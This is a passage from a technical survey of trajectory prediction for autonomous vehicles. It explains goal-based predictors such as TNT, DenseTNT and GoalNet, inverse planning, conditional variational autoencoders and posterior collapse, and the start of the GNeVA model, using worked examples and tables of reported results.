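The last stage gives each of the 50 paths a new score, since a goal can look likely even when the path needed to reach it does not. Neighbouring goals lead to similar paths, so the six highest-scoring paths could be nearly identical. To pick six that differ, TNT uses non-maximum suppression, a method from object detection. It takes the best path first, then goes down the ranking and accepts a path only if it is far enough from every path already accepted.

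The paper reports errors after each stage on Argoverse:

| Predictions scored | Final error of the best (metres) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 most probable goals | 0.53 | 2.7% |
| 6 most probable goals | 1.63 | 21.6% |
| 6 paths after re-scoring and suppression | 1.29 | 9.3% |

The 50 goals nearly always include a good one, so most of the remaining misses come from choosing the wrong six. Later work focused mainly on improving this choice.

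### Choosing the set of goals

Non-maximum suppression needs a threshold, the distance below which two predictions count as duplicates. *DenseTNT* (Gu, Sun and Zhao, 2021) points out that no single threshold suits every scene. Two invented scenes, in which the predictor may keep two of three goals, show why.

| Scene | Most probable goal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Straight on (40%) | Straight on, 5 m further (35%) | Right turn, 20 m away (25%) |
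| Two-lane road | Stay in lane (45%) | Neighbouring lane, 3.5 m to the side (40%) | Stay in lane, 8 m further back (15%) |

At the junction, a three-metre threshold keeps two versions of going straight and loses the right turn. A six-metre threshold fixes this, but on the two-lane road it removes the lane change, which has a 40 percent chance of happening.

Gu and colleagues instead look for the set of goals with the lowest expected error:

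expected error of a set = Σ p(c) × (distance from c to the nearest goal in the set)

The sum runs over all candidates c. At the junction, keeping both straight goals gives an expected error of 0.25 × 20 = 5 metres, while keeping one straight goal and the right turn gives 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 metres. On the two-lane road, keeping one goal in each lane gives 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 metres, while keeping two goals in the same lane gives 0.40 × 3.5 = 1.4 metres. The rule selects a sensible pair in both scenes without a threshold.

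Six goals can be chosen from hundreds of candidates in too many ways to check them all. DenseTNT first used a search that repeatedly moves the goals a little at random and generally keeps the changes that help. The search took up to 100 milliseconds per scene on eight processors, so Gu and colleagues trained a network to output a good set directly. Each recording contains only one future, not six correct goals, so the network was trained on sets found by the search.

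DenseTNT also uses more candidates than TNT. It covers the road surface within three metres of each centre line with points one metre apart, which lets it distinguish a car near the kerb from one near the middle of the road. To limit the computation, it first scores whole lanes and ignores the unlikely ones. On Argoverse, the two changes had these effects:

| Candidates | Selection | Miss rate, tuned for miss rate | Final error, tuned for final error |
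|---|---|---|---|
| Centre lines only | Suppression | 9.5% | 1.33 m |
| Road surface | Suppression | 8.2% | 1.26 m |
| Road surface | Search | 7.0% | 1.05 m |
| Road surface | Trained network | 7.0% | 1.05 m |

DenseTNT achieves its best miss rate and its best final error with different tunings. The network tuned for miss rate has a final error of 1.37 metres, and the one tuned for final error has a miss rate of 9.7 percent. A simpler network without goals, trained to output six paths directly, had a final error of 1.25 metres but missed in 13.3 percent of cases. So on familiar roads, goals mainly help to cover the different modes and don't improve every score. Results were similar in the 2021 Waymo challenge, where a version of DenseTNT came first on mean average precision but had an average error of 1.04 metres, compared with 0.61 metres for another entry in the top five.

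A better selection rule cannot correct the probabilities it uses. If the predictor gives a right turn a probability of 2 percent when it should be 25 percent, the set with the lowest expected error may well leave out the turn.

Other models define goals differently. *GANet* (2022) predicts goal areas because exact coordinates are hard to predict and an area lets the model use more of the surrounding road. Lu and colleagues' model uses continuous distributions over goals, fitted by variational inference. Transformer predictors represent goals as queries, vectors of numbers that the network uses to gather relevant information from the scene. Each query produces one path and its probability. MTR ties each query to a typical end point, found by clustering the end points in the training data. These typical end points are positions relative to the vehicle, such as 30 metres ahead and 10 to the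 left, so they do not come from the map of the new place. The network still uses that map to predict the path.

*Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning and Adaptive Prompting* (Messaoud et al., 2025) uses learned queries that need neither clustering nor suppression. In cross-domain tests, the model's final error, adjusted for the probability of the best path, was 11.8 percent lower with pretraining than without it. That comparison measures the benefit of pretraining and gives little evidence of whether the queries themselves transfer well.

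### Goals from the map of a new city

Map-based goals will probably carry over to new roads. A predictor that draws its candidate goals from the local map gets five exits at a five-way junction and two at a simple fork, whereas a fixed list of typical paths from the training city may have none that fits the five-way junction. The map-based predictor also scores every candidate with the same network, so it can learn how a car's motion relates to a lane instead of learning particular junctions.

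*Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2020), from Uber's self-driving unit, applies this idea in a predictor called GoalNet. GoalNet finds every lane within two metres of the target vehicle's centre and follows the lane connections for 80 metres, the distance a car travels in six seconds at 30 miles per hour. Each route through the lanes becomes one candidate goal. A goal here therefore includes both a destination and the route to it, but does not specify how far along the route the car will be after six seconds.

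GoalNet also describes motion relative to each route, using the distance travelled along it and the sideways distance from it. A car that follows its lane at ten metres per second is at (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0) after one, two and three seconds, whether the lane is straight or bends sharply. In ordinary map coordinates, the same behaviour would look different on every bend, and the network would have to learn each shape.

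For each route, the network receives a strip of map 80 metres long and four metres wide, with the curvature, traffic signs and signals, and nearby vehicles. It also receives a path extrapolated from the car's current speed and acceleration, in the coordinates of that route. If this path soon drifts away from the right-turn route, that is evidence that the car is not turning right.

Zhang and colleagues trained GoalNet and two other predictors, MTP and MultiPath, on data from one American city and tested them on another with more unusual roads. MTP learns to predict three paths without using candidates, while MultiPath adjusts 64 typical paths taken from the training data. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the most probable path over six seconds.

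| Predictor | Training city | New city | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoalNet | 2.59 | 2.62 | 1.2% |
| MTP | 2.66 | 2.89 | 8.7% |
| MultiPath | 2.86 | 3.30 | 15.4% |

No model was trained on the second city, so it is unknown how the three predictors compare with a local model. But all three were tested on the same roads, and GoalNet's error was 9 percent lower than MTP's in the second city, compared with 3 percent lower in the training city. This is decent evidence that something in GoalNet's design transfers better.

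It is less clear that predicting goals explains GoalNet's better results, because its inputs also differ from those of its rivals. The rival models receive an overhead picture of the scene and work on a square of features covering 40 by 40 metres around the car, while GoalNet's strips extend 80 metres along each route. Features near the edge of the square carry some information from further away, but GoalNet still gets much more direct information about the road the car will reach after five seconds.

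Zhang and colleagues removed parts of GoalNet one at a time and measured the error on turning vehicles. The average error of the most probable path rose from 3.44 to 3.66 metres without route-based coordinates, and to 4.04 metres without the extrapolated motion. They did not report these results separately for the new city, so the comparisons show what helps on turns in general but leave the reason for the better transfer uncertain. The data is also private and covers only two cities in one country.

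A predictor may generate the right candidate goals on a new map but give them the wrong probabilities. For example, one that has learned to predict a right turn for every slowing car would include the correct exits among its candidates but still rank the wrong one highest. Best-of-six scores would not show this error, but Zhang and colleagues scored the most probable path, which helps to reveal it.

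### Inverse planning

Inverse planning replaces the learned score with an explicit argument about costs. Drivers mostly choose reasonably quick and comfortable ways to get where they are going, so a goal is likely if the observed motion is a cheap way of reaching it. One common way to write this is:

extra cost of g = (cost of the observed motion + cheapest way on to g) − cheapest way to g from the start

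p(g | observed motion) ∝ p(g) × exp(−β × extra cost of g)

Here p(g) is the probability of the goal before seeing the motion, and β is how strictly drivers keep to the best option. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to one.

In this invented example, the oncoming car from earlier has just slowed sharply. Cost combines travel time and discomfort, and β is 1.

| | Straight on | Right turn |
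|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way from the start | 10 | 12 |
| Cheapest way that includes the observed slowing | 13 | 12.5 |
| Extra cost | 3 | 0.5 |
| Probability before the slowing | 70% | 30% |
| Probability after the slowing | 16% | 84% |

For going straight, 0.7 × exp(−3) is 0.035. For turning right, 0.3 × exp(−0.5) is 0.182. Scaling these to add up to 100 percent gives 16 percent for going straight and 84 percent for turning right. Slowing down wastes time for a driver who is going straight, while a driver who is turning has to slow down anyway.

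If a raised crossing is added in front of the junction, every driver has to slow for it, so the lowest cost of going straight on rises to 12.5, and the extra cost for that goal falls to 0.5. If the extra cost of turning right stays at 0.5, the slowing no longer favours either goal, and the probabilities return to 70 and 30 percent. A network trained in a city without such crossings would have to learn this from new data, whereas the inverse planner gets it right immediately if the crossing is on its map and its costs account for it.

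An engineer can inspect every number in this calculation and see which one led to the 84 percent, so inverse planning is more transparent than a learned score. (Whether a map of goal probabilities explains a neural network's prediction is a separate question.) But the result depends on the costs and β, which someone has to choose. If β were 2, the same slowing would raise the probability of a right turn to 98 percent. Drivers who are lost, distracted or unusually cautious also behave in ways that no reasonable cost would favour.

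IGP2 is an inverse planner for autonomous driving. A related system, GRIT, replaces the planning step with decision trees learned from recorded driving. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about features of the scene, such as whether the car is pointing within 20 degrees of the goal. The answers determine a score for how well the motion fits that goal.

Decision trees suit formal verification, which means proving that a property holds for every possible input. A very small tree might give a goal a score of 0.9 when the car points within 20 degrees of it and 0.2 otherwise. A program called a solver can check each branch and prove that the goal never scores above 0.2 when the car points further away. Testing a neural network on a million recordings gives no such guarantee about the next one. The proof does not show that the tree's scores are accurate, though. If drivers in a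 new city swing wide before turning, 0.2 may be a bad estimate.

*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) tests OGRIT, a version of GRIT for scenes in which something blocks part of the view, on an unseen dataset. The researchers trained it on roundabouts from the openDD dataset and tested it on a roundabout from another dataset, rounD. For this test, they used only one feature, the angle to the goal, because it generalises well. OGRIT gave the true goal a significantly higher probability than IGP2 did. A recurrent neural network did better than both, especially after the vehicle had completed 60 percent of its path.

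This result counts against the argument that inverse planning generalises better because it does not depend on training data. IGP2 learns nothing from recordings, but in this test it was less accurate than two systems trained elsewhere. The comparison between those two is not quite even, because the neural network was given the vehicle's whole history and OGRIT only its current state. A developer who needs provable properties may accept some loss of accuracy, but the neural network's lead means that this loss can persist on unfamiliar roads.

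Learning the costs from data is a possible compromise. *GoIRL* does this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that make the recorded driving a sensible choice. It computes the rewards from features of the lane network, samples several plans based on them, and generates a path from each plan. The paper reports better generalisation than existing supervised models. But because a neural network produces the rewards, they are harder to check than a few costs chosen by an engineer.

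### When the candidates are wrong

A predictor that chooses among candidate goals needs a suitable one to choose. If a driver turns into an unmapped car park, TNT has no candidate there and divides all the probability among wrong places, so its forecast may still look confident. *Map adaptive multimodal trajectory prediction* (2023) points out a similar problem with predicting a fixed number of paths, since three paths cannot cover every option at a four-way junction.

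Before training anything, developers can check how well the candidate goals cover a new city by measuring the distance from each recorded end point to the nearest candidate. If these distances are much larger than in the training city, the problem is the candidates. If they are small but the predictor still misses, the problem is in how it scores or selects candidates. Settings that worked in the training city may also need to change. GoalNet's 80-metre routes suit city streets but are too short for a six-second prediction at 60 miles per hour, when a car covers about 160 metres.

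The obvious remedy is to add candidates, and the right number depends on the scene. *A Survey on Deep-Learning Approaches for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes a reimplementation of TNT that varies the number from scene to scene, because a fixed number can fail to cover a large enough area. Placing candidates across the whole road surface, as DenseTNT does, also helps with cars away from the centre line, but neither change puts a candidate in the unmapped car park.

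Outdated maps are harder to notice. Suppose roadworks have moved a lane four metres to the left. The predictor will draw smooth paths along the old lane, and an engineer who views them on the same old map will find nothing wrong. The error shows only when vehicles keep ending up to the left of their predicted paths. One car may do this because its driver is unusual, but if ten in a row do it at the same place, the map is probably wrong.

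*A Lightweight Goal-Based model for Trajectory Prediction* (2022) avoids this dependence by deriving possible goals from the vehicle's state and kinematics instead of the map, and reports better results on nuScenes than many established methods. But these goals lack the advantage that map-based goals have in a new city, because a car's motion before a junction does not show how many exits the junction has. Using both kinds of goal would be safer than relying on either alone.

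GoalNet does something like this to handle drivers who leave their lanes. Besides the paths for its mapped routes, it predicts a free path, which need not follow any of them and mostly continues the car's current motion. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a car follows its lane and the free path has a probability of 2 percent. In another, a car is passing the vehicle ahead and does not strictly follow its route, and the probability is 27 percent. A rising probability for the free path is a useful warning that the mapped routes do not explain the car's motion.

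The free path has two limitations. It mostly continues the current motion, so it is unlikely to predict that a driver is about to leave the lane or return to it. It is also trained on loose labels, because GoalNet counts a driver as following a route if the car stays within five metres of it. Lanes are mostly three to four metres wide, so a driver can move over by a full lane's width and still be labelled as following the route.

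The remaining failure occurs when different intentions lead to the same end point. For example, if a fallen branch lies in the middle of a wide road, half the drivers might pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half 1.5 metres to the right, and all then return to the centre. A model with one path per goal will tend to learn the average, which runs straight through the branch. The end point is correct, so the final error is zero and the mistake doesn't show up in minFDE. To detect it, a developer has to look at the error in the middle of the path or check the path for collisions.

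Short prediction periods cause a milder version of the same problem. If the oncoming car approaches the junction slowly, it may reach only the entrance within three seconds, whether or not it will turn. The goal map then shows a single patch of probability at the entrance, which looks certain even though the map doesn't show whether the car will turn. GoalNet can keep the routes separate because its goals extend beyond the prediction period. But when several routes fit a recording equally well, its training labels give them equal probabilities, so its forecast for a slow car may partly reflect this labelling rule rather than how often drivers turn.

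The most direct remedy is to predict several paths per goal. One version of GoalNet predicts two paths for each route, which can represent slowing down and speeding up. On nuScenes, this reduced the average error of the best of three paths from 1.77 to 1.41 metres, but increased the error of the single most probable path from 2.13 to 2.44 metres. The second path makes it more likely that one of the predictions is right, but the model can also rank the wrong path first.

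## Representing intentions with latent variables

A goal captures the part of a driver's intention that can be marked on a map. But a driver may also intend to go first or to give way, and recordings do not label such choices. Some predictors represent them with a latent variable z, which takes the place of the goal in the formula from goal-based prediction:

p(s | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(s | z, x)

Here x is again the scene and s a future path. If z is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

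Without a latent variable, a network that outputs a single path tends to average the possible futures, as Lee, Choi and colleagues (2017) point out in *DESIRE*.

Latent variables make training harder. A recording shows where the vehicle ended up, which gives the correct goal, but it does not include the correct value of z. The model has to infer which value fits each recording while it is still learning what each value represents.

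### The conditional variational autoencoder

The conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) handles this with three parts, usually all neural networks:

- The prior takes the scene and outputs p(z | x), the probability of each value of z before the future is known. Some designs use a fixed distribution instead.
- The decoder takes the scene and one value of z, and outputs a path or a distribution over paths, p(s | z, x).
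- The encoder takes the scene and the recorded future, and outputs q(z | x, s), an estimate of which values of z could have led to that future.

In training, the encoder processes a recording, the model draws a value of z from the encoder's output, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the recorded future from that value and the scene. At prediction time there is no recorded future, so the model does not use the encoder. It draws z from the prior, decodes it, and repeats this with new values of z to get several paths.

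Ideally, training would maximise log p(s | x), the log probability of the recorded path. This is often too expensive, because it means running the decoder for every possible z. The CVAE instead maximises a quantity that is never larger, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), where "evidence" is the statistical name for p(s | x):

ELBO = average of log p(s | z, x) over z drawn from q − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z | x))

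The average is the reconstruction term. It rewards the encoder for choosing values of z from which the decoder can reproduce the recorded path, and the decoder for using them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Subtracting it rewards the encoder for staying close to the prior, which is important because z comes only from the prior at prediction time. It also rewards a learned prior for predicting the encoder's distribution.

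In an invented scene, z has two values. For value 1 the decoder mostly predicts going straight, and for value 2 it mostly predicts turning right. The prior gives the two values probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The car then turns right. The decoder gave the recorded path a probability of 1 percent under value 1 and 50 percent under value 2, so the path's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.206, and its natural logarithm is −1.58. The table shows the ELBO for three possible encoder outputs.

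| Encoder's probability for value 2 | Reconstruction term | KL term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.65 | 0.02 | −2.67 |
| 100% | −0.69 | 0.92 | −1.61 |
| 97% | −0.81 | 0.77 | −1.58 |

If the encoder gives the values similar probabilities, the penalty is almost zero, but it reconstructs the path badly. Raising the probability of value 2 to 100 percent gives the best reconstruction and the largest penalty. The best output is 97 percent, which is the true probability of value 2 given the recorded turn (0.2 / 0.206). At that output, the ELBO equals the log probability of the recorded turn.

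When z is continuous, the encoder usually outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model computes z = μ + σ × ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. This keeps the randomness outside the network, so training can still adjust μ and σ. Many models also multiply the KL term by a factor β, often far below 1. A small β improves reconstruction, but it lets the encoder put details into z that the prior cannot predict, so predictions may be much worse than the reconstructions in training.

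### Continuous and discrete latent variables

DESIRE uses a continuous z and draws it from the same standard normal distribution in every scene, so the decoder determines how likely each manoeuvre is. If z were a single number, the decoder could turn every value below −0.52 into a right turn and the rest into another manoeuvre, which would give right turns a probability of 30 percent. But a neural decoder's output changes smoothly with z, so values close to −0.52 would produce paths between the two manoeuvres.

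The sampled paths are also unranked. DESIRE adds a second network that scores each path by its accumulated reward, a method borrowed from inverse reinforcement learning, and then shifts the paths to improve them. Lee and colleagues tested it on about 2,500 examples from KITTI, an older driving dataset, drawing 50 paths per vehicle. The table gives the error four seconds ahead.

| Predictor | Path scored | Error (metres) |
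|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Its only path | 5.62 |
| Recurrent network | Its only path | 3.86 |
| CVAE alone | One random path | 6.16 |
| CVAE alone | Best of five random paths | 3.07 |
| DESIRE | Top-ranked path | 4.45 |
| DESIRE | Best of the top five | 2.06 |

One random sample from the CVAE was worse than linear regression, and even DESIRE's top-ranked path was worse than the recurrent network's. Lee and colleagues argue that a direct predictor with a lower error is not necessarily better if it achieves that error by averaging different futures. That is fair, but choosing the best path after the outcome is known also improves the best-of-five figures.

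*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) uses a discrete z with 25 values. The model can run the decoder for all 25, so it computes the sum over z exactly instead of sampling. The prior network gives each value a probability that depends on the scene. The model can output the most probable path, samples, or the full distribution for a planner to use. For vehicles, the decoder outputs acceleration and steering rate, and a simple motion model converts these into positions, so the predicted paths never have a car sliding sideways. The training objective also includes a term that increases how much information z carries about the scene.

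According to Salzmann and colleagues, a discrete z is easier to interpret because one can draw the paths for each value. This helps, but training neither names the values nor keeps their meaning constant across scenes. Value 7 could stand for a right turn at a junction and for slowing down on a straight road.

Later predictors have kept this structure more than the training method. The queries in MTR work much like the values of a discrete latent variable, but MTR ties each one to a typical end point. It can therefore use the recorded end point to choose which query to train, without an encoder.

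Other work keeps the encoder and changes the prior. In *Trajectory Forecasting through Low-Rank Adaptation of Discrete Latent Codes*, Benaglia, Porrello and colleagues (2024) encode a future trajectory as a sequence of entries from a learned table, called a codebook, and adjust those entries to the past motion. A diffusion model then generates new sequences by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They tested the method on recordings of a university campus, basketball and American football, so its accuracy in road traffic is unknown.

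### When the decoder ignores the latent variable

CVAEs can fail through posterior collapse, in which the posterior (the distribution of z given the actual future) equals the prior for every recording. The latent variable then carries no information about the future, and the decoder learns to predict without using it.

Collapse tends to begin early in training, before the decoder has learned to use z. The encoder can then reduce the KL term to zero by matching the prior, with little effect on reconstruction. After that, z contains no useful information, so the decoder cannot improve reconstruction by using it.

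The invented scene shows why a flexible decoder makes this collapse more likely. Suppose the decoder gives the recorded right turn a probability of 0.206 under both values of z. Distinguishing the two values then doesn't improve the ELBO, so the encoder outputs the prior's 60 and 40 percent. The KL term is zero and the ELBO is −1.58, the same as before, so the objective does not favour the model in which z is meaningful. A decoder that can only output one path with some spread around it would lose accuracy if z collapsed, but training may still get stuck there. Benaglia and colleagues describe the result as predictions concentrated on a single path with low uncertainty.

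In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021) argue that posterior collapse occurs because z is not identifiable, meaning that its values fit the data equally well, as in the example. They note that researchers often blame neural networks or optimisation problems instead. They propose models designed to make z identifiable.

A developer can detect collapse by computing the average KL term on held-out recordings, where a value near zero suggests collapse, or by varying z in a fixed scene and checking whether the path changes. A common remedy is to start training with a small β and raise it gradually. A codebook also helps, because the encoder picks the nearest entry and no penalty pulls it towards a fixed prior.

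### Ignoring the other vehicles

A predictor can pass both of these checks and still ignore the surrounding traffic. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2021), in *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling*, call this social posterior collapse. Suppose a car on a motorway brakes because another vehicle merges in front of it. During training, the encoder receives the recorded future, which includes the braking, so it can encode the braking in z without using the merging vehicle. The recorded future isn't available at prediction time, so if the model has never learned to use the merging vehicle, it will predict braking in some samples and not in others, whether or not anyone is merging.

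A fixed prior makes this worse, because the KL term then penalises all the information in z, including information about other vehicles. Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, since it also lets the encoder copy more from the recorded future.

To detect the collapse, Tang and colleagues examined the model's attention weights, which it uses to combine information from surrounding vehicles. Ordinary attention gives every vehicle some weight, however small, so it is hard to tell which ones the model ignores. The researchers used a version that can assign a weight of exactly zero and measured the agent ratio, the share of surrounding vehicles with a weight above zero. A ratio close to zero means the model ignores nearly all of them.

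They replaced the fixed prior with one computed from the scene, so that the KL term penalises only the information that the recorded future adds. They also added a separate decoder, used only in training, that predicts the path from a z drawn from this prior. This decoder receives no information from the recorded future, so it has to rely on the scene, including the other vehicles. The table shows the results on Argoverse's validation data, averaged over five training runs.

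| Model | Agent ratio | Final error, one path (metres) | Final error, best of six (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 1.3% | 4.17 | 2.33 |
| Prior from the scene | 0.4% | 3.85 | 2.09 |
| Prior from the scene and extra decoder | 28.5% | 3.52 | 1.98 |

Changing the prior improved accuracy, but the model used information about other vehicles only when the extra decoder was added. On INTERACTION's motorway merges, the best-of-six final error was 0.42 metres with the fixed prior, 0.40 with the scene-based prior, and 0.32 with both changes. At the dataset's intersections, the extra decoder did not reduce the error, which was 0.70 metres with it and 0.68 without it. Tang and colleagues suggest that behaviour at intersections depends heavily on location, so a model can predict well in familiar places without using information about the traffic.

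The differences were larger on the INTERACTION challenge's generalisation track, which tests unfamiliar scenarios. The final error, apparently averaged over the sampled paths, was 3.85 metres with the fixed prior, 4.22 with the prior from the scene, and 2.70 with both the scene prior and the extra decoder. Tang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mainly from using the other vehicles, but their figures support this only in part. Another model trained with the extra decoder still collapsed, with an agent ratio of 0.4 percent, and its error was 3.39 metres. So 0.83 of the 1.52 metres gained by adding the extra decoder also appeared in a model that ignored the traffic. Each figure also comes from a single trained model, so some of the difference may be chance.

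A higher agent ratio is not always better. On pedestrian recordings, it rose from 35 percent with the fixed prior to 63 percent with both changes, but the best-of-20 final error also rose, from 0.50 to 0.54 metres. *Causal Agents* found that most road users in a scene are irrelevant to the driver, so a model that uses everyone may be using many road users it doesn't need. The ratio can also fail to detect a problem. When Tang and colleagues removed the lanes from the model's input for merges, all three versions had similar ratios, although the version with the fixed prior lost much more accuracy. Deleting the relevant vehicles, as Jost and colleagues did, is a useful second check because it works for any predictor.

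Tang and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a discrete latent variable, as in Trajectron++, might prevent the problem. A choice among 25 values holds less than five bits, too little to encode a whole path, so the decoder would have to get the rest from the scene.

### Building the meaning into the decoder

So far, z means whatever training makes it mean. Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, fix its meaning in advance. Their Descriptive Variational Autoencoder has an ordinary neural encoder, which takes in the motion of the target vehicle and up to eight neighbours, but its decoder consists of two equations with nothing left to learn:

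distance forward at time t = v × t + ½ × a × t²

distance sideways at time t = λ × [S(μ × (t − 2.5)) − S(−2.5 × μ)]

Here v is the current speed and S(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The prediction covers five seconds, so the curve is centred on 2.5 seconds. The three latent variables supply the acceleration a, the size and direction λ of the sideways movement, and its abruptness μ. The encoder can reduce the error only by outputting sensible values for them.

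With λ = 3.5 and μ = 2, the vehicle has moved 0.1 metres to the left after one second, 1.7 metres after 2.5 seconds and 3.5 metres after five seconds, which is a typical lane change. With the same λ but μ = 0.25, it moves only 1.1 metres in five seconds, so an engineer has to read λ and μ together.

Neumeier and colleagues used highD, a drone dataset of German motorways, with three seconds of history as input. The descriptive model's sideways error was about 2.85 metres or less in 95 percent of cases. A conventional variational autoencoder with 214,613 trainable parameters was only slightly more accurate than the descriptive model, which had 30,020. Both were almost 50 percent more accurate than assuming constant velocity.

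Because the variables have known meanings, simple rules can be used to check the forecasts. Neumeier and colleagues classify a forecast as keeping the lane if μ is below 0.25 or λ is between −0.85 and 0.85, and otherwise as a lane change in the direction given by the sign of λ. This classification was correct in 76 percent of cases on average. They also propose rejecting any forecast with a λ beyond ±8, since no normal motorway manoeuvre moves a car that far sideways. This rule would still miss forecasts that are plausible but wrong, such as a lane change that never happens.

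The small loss of accuracy is encouraging, but the test measured only sideways error and compared the model only with the researchers' own baselines. An error of 2.85 metres is most of a lane's width. At test time the researchers used the mean of each latent variable instead of sampling, so the model output one path and they did not test it on several modes. The equations cannot describe a turn at a junction, or a driver who pulls out to overtake and returns within five seconds. Neumeier and colleagues accept that other kinds of road need a more general decoder.

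### Inferring the exit first

In *Multi-modal Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Behavior via an Interpretable Model*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2019) infer part of the intention separately instead of leaving it all to the latent variable. They study an eight-branch, single-lane roundabout in Berkeley. Typically, car A waits to enter while car B approaches on the roundabout. If B leaves before reaching A, the two never meet, so A's movement depends on where B exits.

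Their method compares B's recent track with a reference path for each possible exit. It uses dynamic time warping, which measures how far two tracks differ after stretching them in time to match, so a slow car can still fit a path well. If D_i is the resulting distance for exit i, then

likelihood of exit i = exp(−D_i) / Σ exp(−D_j)

The method uses Bayes' rule to combine this with the previous probabilities, and repeats the update as B moves. A CVAE then takes the exit and the recent motion as inputs and generates the paths of both cars together. Its two-dimensional latent variable represents the variation in the paths that the exit doesn't determine.

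After training, Hu and colleagues varied z in an example and plotted the results. Lowering one dimension sped up car B, so that it passed ahead of car A instead of yielding. Raising the other slowed down car A. The model learned this distinction without labels for which car went first. However, the researchers had to inspect the results to find what each dimension meant, and training does not fix these meanings. The prior is a standard normal distribution, which is unchanged by rotation, so another training run could put the same distinction on a different axis. The Descriptive Variational Autoencoder does not have this problem because its equations define each variable.

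Adding the exit had mixed effects on the scores:

| Model | Mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| CVAE with inferred exit | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| CVAE without it | 0.16 | 2.57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.15 | 2.10 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.20 | 3.05 |

Lower is better in both columns. The squared error nearly tripled, so the typical error was about 1.7 times as large. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because the score averages over all samples and penalises every path to an exit the driver did not take. The likelihood score improved greatly, but Hu and colleagues calculated it from only the mean and variance, as if the samples formed a single bell curve. A model can do well on this score by spreading its samples widely enough, so the result shows that the other models were overconfident, but not that the new one found the right modes.

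The forecasts also cover only one second, and all 1,534 recordings used for training and testing come from the same roundabout in Berkeley. The model receives the intended exit as one of eight numbered branches. An engineer can easily interpret these numbers, but they have no meaning at another roundabout. Goals taken from a local map can be easy to interpret and also transfer to new locations.

### Several futures and lack of knowledge

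Latent variable models capture aleatoric uncertainty, the variety in drivers' behaviour, which is often described simply as "capturing uncertainty". Tang and colleagues say explicitly that their latent variables represent the inherent uncertainty in each road user's behaviour. A model that captures this uncertainty can't necessarily detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what it has learned.

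The predictor trained in a city without raised crossings gives a slowing car a 95 percent chance of turning right. If it is a CVAE, about 950 of every 1,000 sampled paths will turn right. Drawing a million samples would estimate the 95 percent more precisely but would not correct it, because every sample uses the same trained weights, and the prior network that supplies z has learned the same shortcut as the rest of the model.

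Expressing epistemic uncertainty requires a distribution over the model's parameters θ, given the training data:

p(s | x, data) = ∫ p(s | x, θ) × p(θ | data) dθ

For each θ, the model still averages over z to get p(s | x, θ). As recordings accumulate, p(θ | data) generally narrows, but the distribution of z may not.

A CVAE uses variational inference to infer a separate latent variable z for each recording, while a Bayesian neural network uses much the same variational bound to infer one distribution over its weights from the whole dataset. The word "variational" in a paper's title therefore does not show which kind of uncertainty the model represents. Lu and colleagues' predictor, for example, uses a Normal-Wishart mixture to put distributions over the parameters of its goal distribution.

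Two of Hu and colleagues' baselines vary the weights, at least approximately. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network at prediction time, so each run uses a slightly different network. Their ensemble trains several networks on different random samples of the data. Hu and colleagues treat the spread from these methods as the same kind of quantity as the spread from the CVAE, and test them only on the roundabout used for training. A better test of the dropout and ensemble methods would be whether their networks' predictions differ more at an unfamiliar roundabout, as an alarm for unfamiliar scenes would require.

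A developer who wants to estimate both kinds of uncertainty can train several CVAEs, draw many paths from each, and measure separately how much the paths vary within each model and how much they differ between models. The developer has to compare the paths rather than the latent values, because the same value of z may mean quite different things in separately trained models.

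## Combining goals and variational inference in one model

In *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, Lu and colleagues propose the Goal-based Neural Variational Agent (GNeVA), which uses latent variables to describe a driver's possible goals. These variables represent which cluster of end points the driver is heading for, where each cluster lies and how far it spreads. To help the model generalise, the researchers treated the positions and spreads as uncertain and restricted which inputs can affect them.

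### From the scene to two sets of features

GNeVA predicts one target vehicle at a time. It first shifts and rotates all coordinates so the target vehicle is at the origin and points in a fixed direction. It represents the scene as polylines, which are chains of short arrows. Each arrow has a start and an end point. Arrows in a vehicle's track also include the vehicle's heading, velocity and dimensions, while those in the map include the type of line. One network encodes the map polylines as vectors of numbers, and another encodes the tracks.

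Two attention modules then combine these vectors, giving more weight to those that matter more for the target vehicle:

- The context attention module has three layers and receives the map, the target vehicle's track and the tracks of the surrounding traffic. Its output determines where the goals lie.
- The interaction attention module has one layer and receives only the tracks. Its output determines how far the goals spread. It ignores any road user without a recorded position at the moment of prediction.

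### A mixture with uncertain parameters

Let g be the goal, a point with two coordinates. GNeVA assumes that each recorded goal comes from one of C clusters, called components:

z ~ Categorical(π)

g | z = c ~ N(μ_c, Λ_c⁻¹)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from". The first line picks component c with probability π_c and records the choice in the latent variable z. The second line draws the goal from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on μ_c, with precision matrix Λ_c, the inverse of the covariance matrix. In one dimension, a standard deviation of 2 metres means a variance of 4 and a precision of 0.25. In two dimensions, the matrix also describes the direction in which the cluster is stretched. For the oncoming car at the junction, one component might cover the road straight ahead and another the road to the right.

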